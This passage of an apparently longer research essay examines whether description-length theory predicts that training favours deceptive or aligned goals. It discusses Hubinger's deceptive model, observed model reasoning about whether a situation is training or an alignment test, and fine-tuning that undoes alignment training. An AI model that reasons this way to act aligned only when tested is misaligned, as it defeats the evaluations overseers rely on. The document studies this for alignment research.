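Training can produce some of the reasoning that a deceptive model would need. OpenAI describes examples on its alignment research site, some from tests designed by the safety lab Apollo Research. By the end of reinforcement learning meant to improve capabilities, a model's reasoning about its situation was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it treated the situation as training or as an alignment test.

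This observation weakens one objection to the deception argument, that the necessary reasoning would be too complicated for training to produce. At least part of that reasoning already occurs. But the observation does not show which goal is shorter, because a model can combine this reasoning with either an intended or an unintended goal.

A model that reasons about what a test rewards can also get it wrong. For example, it may recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, when the right response is to refuse dangerous ones. Hubinger's deceptive model gets perfect scores because it knows exactly what its trainers want. A real model that guesses wrong would lose reward, and training could then change it, whatever the description length of its goal.

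## Which assumptions of the theory fail for real networks?

Whether an aligned goal or a deceptive one takes fewer bits depends on the description language, and nothing about the model determines which language to use. The choice of language is one of several idealisations behind the arguments so far. Others are that someone can find the shortest description, that computing time doesn't matter and, in many cases, that training favours short descriptions. Only some of the results hold without these assumptions.

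### Nobody can find the shortest program

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so every measured length is an upper bound. An upper bound is enough to show that a short edit exists, since all it takes is one working prompt. But a search that finds no short edit doesn't prove that none exists, because it may have missed one.

Some of the published lengths are known to be longer than necessary. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that zip shrinks the weights of their three models by about a fifth, but they left this out of their results because it could lengthen an experiment by as much as two hours. They also tried to build shorter programs by combining a sample of training examples with a few trained numbers that set how strongly each batch counts. This didn't help, and they can't tell whether their programs were already close to the minimum length or the method was poor.

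Mathematical proof can't establish that a particular string has a very high complexity either. In 1974 Chaitin showed that every sound formal system has a limit L, and the system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above L. A program could check all possible proofs in order until it found one that some string has a complexity above 3,000 bits, and then print that string. If the program were 2,012 bits long, the string's complexity would be at most 2,012 bits, which contradicts the proof. A sound system therefore contains no such proof. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, report that L is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines, although nearly all long strings are far more complex than that. The argument still works if the program is given a base model as input and the model's bits aren't counted, so nobody can prove that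 a particular post-trained model is a million bits away from its base model, even if it is.

An experimenter can put a lower bound on description length when the data are known to be random, because no code can shorten more than a small fraction of strings by much. A proof by Blier and Ollivier implies that for 60,000 random labels from ten classes, the chance that a given code saves more than 21 of the 199,316 bits is less than one in a million. Someone who trains a model to recite random secrets therefore knows that the edit is about as long as the secrets. Honesty and the judgement of when to refuse have no such guarantee, because they are not drawn at random.

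Even when two measured lengths are both too high, the difference between them can be too low. Suppose the shortest description of some data together with a model takes 100 bits, and the shortest description of the data given the model takes 80, which leaves 20 bits for the model. If a researcher's codes need 105 and 100 bits, the estimate for the model is only 5 bits. Researchers often use this kind of subtraction to estimate how much information training put into the weights, so those estimates aren't reliable upper or lower bounds.

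### The machine is part of the measurement

Changing the machine can change every program's length by up to a constant, which matters most for short programs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not count Python and its libraries, since anyone who adapts a language model in practice can use them. Their scripts take between 2,080 and 8,376 bits. They acknowledge that someone could abuse this rule by hiding a whole program in a library. The most specialised library they used compresses text with a language model.

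Suppose each program has to include its interpreter and libraries, and these take up 5 megabytes, or 40 million bits. The 4,358-bit program that got Olmo3-32B to solve 72% of the grade-school problems would then be about 40 million bits long, and the 1.2-million-bit program for 78% would be about 41.2 million. The second program is 275 times as long as the first if the interpreter and libraries aren't counted, but only 3% longer if they are. The difference of about 1.2 million bits is the same either way, so it is the better figure to report, at least for two programs that use the same interpreter and libraries.

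A model with seven billion weights can hold an estimated 25 billion bits, and forty million bits would be 0.16% of that. The choice of machine therefore matters little for the content of pre-training, but it matters a great deal for an edit of a few thousand bits.

Neth (2023), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two defenses of Solomonoff's simplicity prior conflict. The first is that the arbitrary choice of machine matters little, because with enough data the constant difference between machines becomes negligible and their predictors converge. The second is that the prior has computable approximations, even though nobody can compute the prior itself. Neth's objection is that these approximations do not always converge with each other, so the usual arguments do not establish both convergence and computability.

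Even full convergence would help little with fine-tuning. The 1,000 LIMA examples compress to about 1.5 million bits, so a constant of 40 million bits could outweigh all the information in them. Also, no amount of training data can distinguish two goals that produce the same behaviour throughout training.

Sterkenburg doubts that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. This is mostly not an objection to Grünwald's defence of short descriptions, because Grünwald recommends them only as a strategy. But even if statisticians should follow that strategy, it doesn't mean a neural network will.

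### Short to describe but hard to predict

The theory defines a string's complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces it, even if that program would take longer than the age of the universe to run. Real networks, however, have a fixed amount of computation for each token.

Rule 30 shows the difference. It is a rule for updating a row of cells, each 0 or 1, where the new value of a cell is

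left neighbour XOR (cell OR right neighbour)

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The cellular automaton rule that uses it fits on one line, so given the starting row, a very short program can compute the row after 48 steps. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict that row from random starting rows of 64 cells, on a dataset of 100 million tokens. The loss never improved, and the models predicted the row no better than chance.

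Pseudorandom generators, the programs computers use to produce random-looking numbers, are designed to have this property. A generator can stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The complexity of those million bits is little more than 256 bits, but if the generator is secure, no reasonably fast program without the seed can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing. No one has proved that secure generators exist, though much of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that they do.

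Finzi and colleagues replace Kolmogorov complexity with a two-part code that has a time limit. Among all programs that run within T steps, let P* be the one that minimises

length of P + average over the data X of −log₂ P(X)

The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with this much computing time can extract. The second term, evaluated at P*, is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that learner. Data from rule 30 have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Data from rule 15 have little of either, because the rule produces a repeating pattern that a model learns quickly. Data from rule 54 have high epiplexity, and the loss on them falls slowly for as long as training continues.

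A model can learn more structure from data even when its loss is higher. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final board placed either before or after the moves. The text was harder to predict when the board came first, but the models extracted more structure from it, presumably because predicting the moves required inferring how the position could have arisen.

Taking computing time into account changes two of the earlier arguments, starting with the limit on how much reward training can add. Given the base model, the problems, the grader and the training script, a random seed is enough to reproduce the whole run, even if it takes months. The edit therefore has a very short description in Kolmogorov's sense, which ignores running time, whatever the model has learned. Finzi and colleagues make the same point about AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Someone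 who had to rebuild the post-trained model within an hour would need a much longer description, such as an adapter file.

The other is the argument that a short edit usually has a short reversal. It uses the symmetry of information, which fails when computing time is limited. Suppose an edit passes a block of 1,000 random bits in the weights through a one-way permutation, a scrambling function that is easy to compute but believed to be infeasible to undo. The program for the edit is short because it needs only the function's code. A short program can also reverse the edit by trying all 2^1000 possible blocks, but the only practical program would have to contain the original bits. Nothing suggests that ordinary alignment training scrambles weights like this, and the experiments in which a few steps of fine-tuning restored a hidden ability suggest that it doesn't. The claim that alignment training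 has a short, practical reversal therefore rests on those experiments rather than on the theorem.

One weakness of epiplexity is that it depends on the chosen time limit as well as the chosen machine. Another is that nobody can search all programs within the limit, so Finzi and colleagues search only among trained neural networks. Their simplest estimate is the area under the loss curve above the final loss, which isn't a strict bound because it subtracts one code length from another. They also use a stricter method, in which a student network trains on text sampled from a teacher network and the message contains only what the student needs to reconstruct the samples. This method typically gives estimates several times smaller, though the two methods usually rank datasets similarly. Another version of the definition gives the program a fixed string, such as a pre-trained model, without counting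 its length. Finzi and colleagues mention that this version could help identify which further data would be most useful to a model, but they don't pursue it.

### Weights are not bits

Counting weights is the most obvious way to measure the information in a network, but it is one of the worst. Blier and Ollivier collected several ways to encode the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, counting any bits needed to describe the network.

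| Code | Length in bits | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| No network, guessing evenly | 166,000 | 10% |
| Every weight at 32 bits | over 428,000,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed network | over 14,000,000 | 93.3% |
| 2,900 trained numbers at 32 bits | over 92,800 | 70% |
| Variational code | 89,000 | 66.5% |
| Prequential code | 45,300 | 93.3% |

The figures marked "over" leave out the labels. The 2,900 numbers specify a position in a randomly chosen subspace of the possible weights, and a random seed can describe that subspace.

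The variational code sends each weight only as precisely as the data require. Sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution α over the weights, training finds a distribution β that fits the data, and the length is

KL(β‖α) + average code length of the labels, with weights drawn from β

On CIFAR-10, the variational code was about twice as long as the prequential code, even though training directly minimised the length of the variational code and not that of the prequential code. On MNIST it was more than five times as long, at 22,200 bits according to the paper's table or 24,100 according to its text. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the optimisation may have been imperfect or the family of distributions too simple, and leave the question open. If they had tried only the variational code, they might have concluded that networks that predict well compress badly.

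The prequential code has its own weakness, because a large network predicts badly when it has seen few examples, and this lengthens the code. One network predicted each new image better than guessing after 1,000 images, but its total code length didn't fall below that of guessing until 5,000. Switching between models as the data grow reduces the extra length.

Classical MDL theory uses ½ log₂ n bits to encode each parameter of a model fitted to n observations. A typical parameter is uncertain by about 1/√n, so there is no point in encoding it more precisely than that. For a model with seven billion weights trained on two trillion tokens, the formula gives about 20 bits per weight, which is more than the 16 bits developers use to store one.

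The formula fails because it assumes that each setting of the weights gives a different model. In a neural network, many different settings compute the same function. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, derive a replacement from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with such redundancy. They consider the set of weights near a solution whose loss is at most ε worse, and ask how fast its volume shrinks as ε gets smaller. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the volume is proportional to

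ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. Take a model with two weights. If the excess loss is w₁² + w₂², the good settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the excess loss is only w₁², the second weight doesn't matter. The good settings then form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½, and describing a point in it takes half as many extra bits each time the tolerance shrinks. For n observations, the leading term of the cost becomes λ log₂ n instead of (d/2) log₂ n, where d is the number of weights. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and that some setting of the weights matches their source exactly, neither of which is true of a language model and its training text.

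Urdshals and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many points in training. They rounded the weights of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training, with R² of at least 0.98. The fits leave out some checkpoints. Both quantities also rise during training, and plotting the rounding against training steps gives a similar curve, so the fit is weaker evidence than its R² suggests.

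Estimates of λ can't yet serve as measurements in bits. For models with millions to billions of weights, they came out in the hundreds. If λ were 500, describing the model would take about 20,000 bits for a trillion tokens of data. That is 2.5 kilobytes, far less than anyone expects a language model to need. Urdshals and colleagues list these unrealistic values among the problems with current methods, along with sensitivity to settings such as the sampling temperature. They therefore compare λ only between checkpoints of the same model, measured with the same settings.

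### What a compressed model guarantees

A loose upper bound on a model's length can still be useful. The bound given earlier for updates from reward training also applies to whole language models: if a model fits its training data and compresses to C bits, its loss on new data is unlikely to be much higher than its training loss. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, obtained useful bounds of this kind for models as large as LLaMA2-70B by counting tokens instead of documents as data points. The formula is nearly the same as before, but m now counts tokens and the square root is multiplied by Δ, the range of possible losses on a single token. Mixing a small share of random guessing into the predictions keeps Δ finite.

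Suppose Δ is 18 bits and the dataset has 1.2 trillion tokens, the size of the one they used. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 billion bits, and the bound is about 3.6 bits per token. At 16 bits per weight, the bound is about 10 bits per token. Guessing uniformly among 32,000 tokens gives a loss of 15 bits per token, so the 16-bit model gets a much less informative guarantee than the 2-bit model, although the two models are almost the same.

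The guarantee covers only contexts that occurred in the training data, with the next token sampled afresh. It doesn't cover new kinds of prompts, including most of those people write to get around alignment training. Lotfi and colleagues found looser guarantees for the chat versions of LLaMA, which predict ordinary text less well. In another experiment, they found that as compression increased, models lost memorised facts sooner than the ability to recognise patterns.

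In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) used the area under the loss curve to estimate the information in Pythia checkpoints trained on about 20 tokens per weight. The information grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large contained about twice as much, or half as much per weight. For seven billion weights, their fit gives about 50 billion bits, twice the estimate based on memorising random data. The difference between the two estimates is larger than the size of any plausible alignment edit. The square-root growth implies that larger models should generalise better, but Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain why trained models contain so little information.

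### Does gradient descent prefer short descriptions?

A common explanation is that training has a built-in preference for simple functions. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested a version of this in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021) by comparing how often gradient descent arrives at a particular function with how often randomly chosen weights that fit the training data compute it. The two probabilities were closely correlated. In *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues studied small networks that give a yes-or-no answer to seven binary inputs. There are 2^128 such functions, and random weights produced simple ones far more often than complex ones. When the researchers started training from weights that weaken this preference, the trained networks generalised worse.

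These results support a simplicity prior that gives a function higher probability if more settings of the network's weights compute it. The code of Urdshals and colleagues assigns short descriptions in the same way. In effect, the network's architecture replaces the reference machine. Functions that are short in this code are often short in Python too, but they don't have to be. The experiments also used networks far smaller than language models.

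*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) approaches Solomonoff's predictor more directly. The researchers ran random programs on a universal machine and trained transformers and other networks to predict the output. The networks learned general strategies for predicting it. The preference for short programs came from the data, because short programs turn up more often when programs are drawn at random. The study shows that a network can learn to predict in roughly this way, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would produce the same preference if the data didn't favor short programs.

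The clearest evidence against a general preference for short programs comes from Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. They first prove that there is a description-length objective for transformers whose minimiser, as the network's size limits grow, compresses any dataset as well as the best two-part code does, apart from a constant. The proof sets a transformer's weights so that it interprets a program stored in trainable tokens in front of the input. They then build a practical objective of this kind, which encodes weights in fewer bits when they cluster around a few values.

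The researchers tested the new objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A one-line program can do this. The table compares ordinary training with two runs that used the new objective, one starting from random weights and the other from weights the researchers had constructed to solve the task.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
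|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Constructed | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective correctly favours the constructed solution, which has the shorter description and is the one that generalises. But gradient descent from random weights, using the same objective, ended with a description more than 3,000 times as long. A learner that followed the simplicity prior would have favoured the constructed solution by odds of about 2^2,800,000 to 1. In a simpler task, the shared prior had collapsed into a single broad cluster of values, whereas the constructed solution had several narrow ones. Shaw and colleagues suspect that this kind of collapse is part of the problem.

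Rule 30 is another short program that training failed to find. What training finds also depends on the optimiser. In the poisoned-data experiments, the hidden German appeared with AdamW but not with plain gradient descent. Gradient descent clearly avoids most of the absurd functions that fit its training data, but it tends to find functions that are easy to reach by small steps from the starting weights, and these can differ greatly from functions that are short to write down.

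Fine-tuning starts from pre-trained weights, so it can probably learn more changes easily than training from random weights can. The parity result still complicates the proposal to compare two possible changes by the smallest adapter that produces each, because the experiment would find the smallest adapter that training can reach. That adapter's size is the right measure for predicting what training will do, but it may be thousands of times the size of the smallest adapter that exists.
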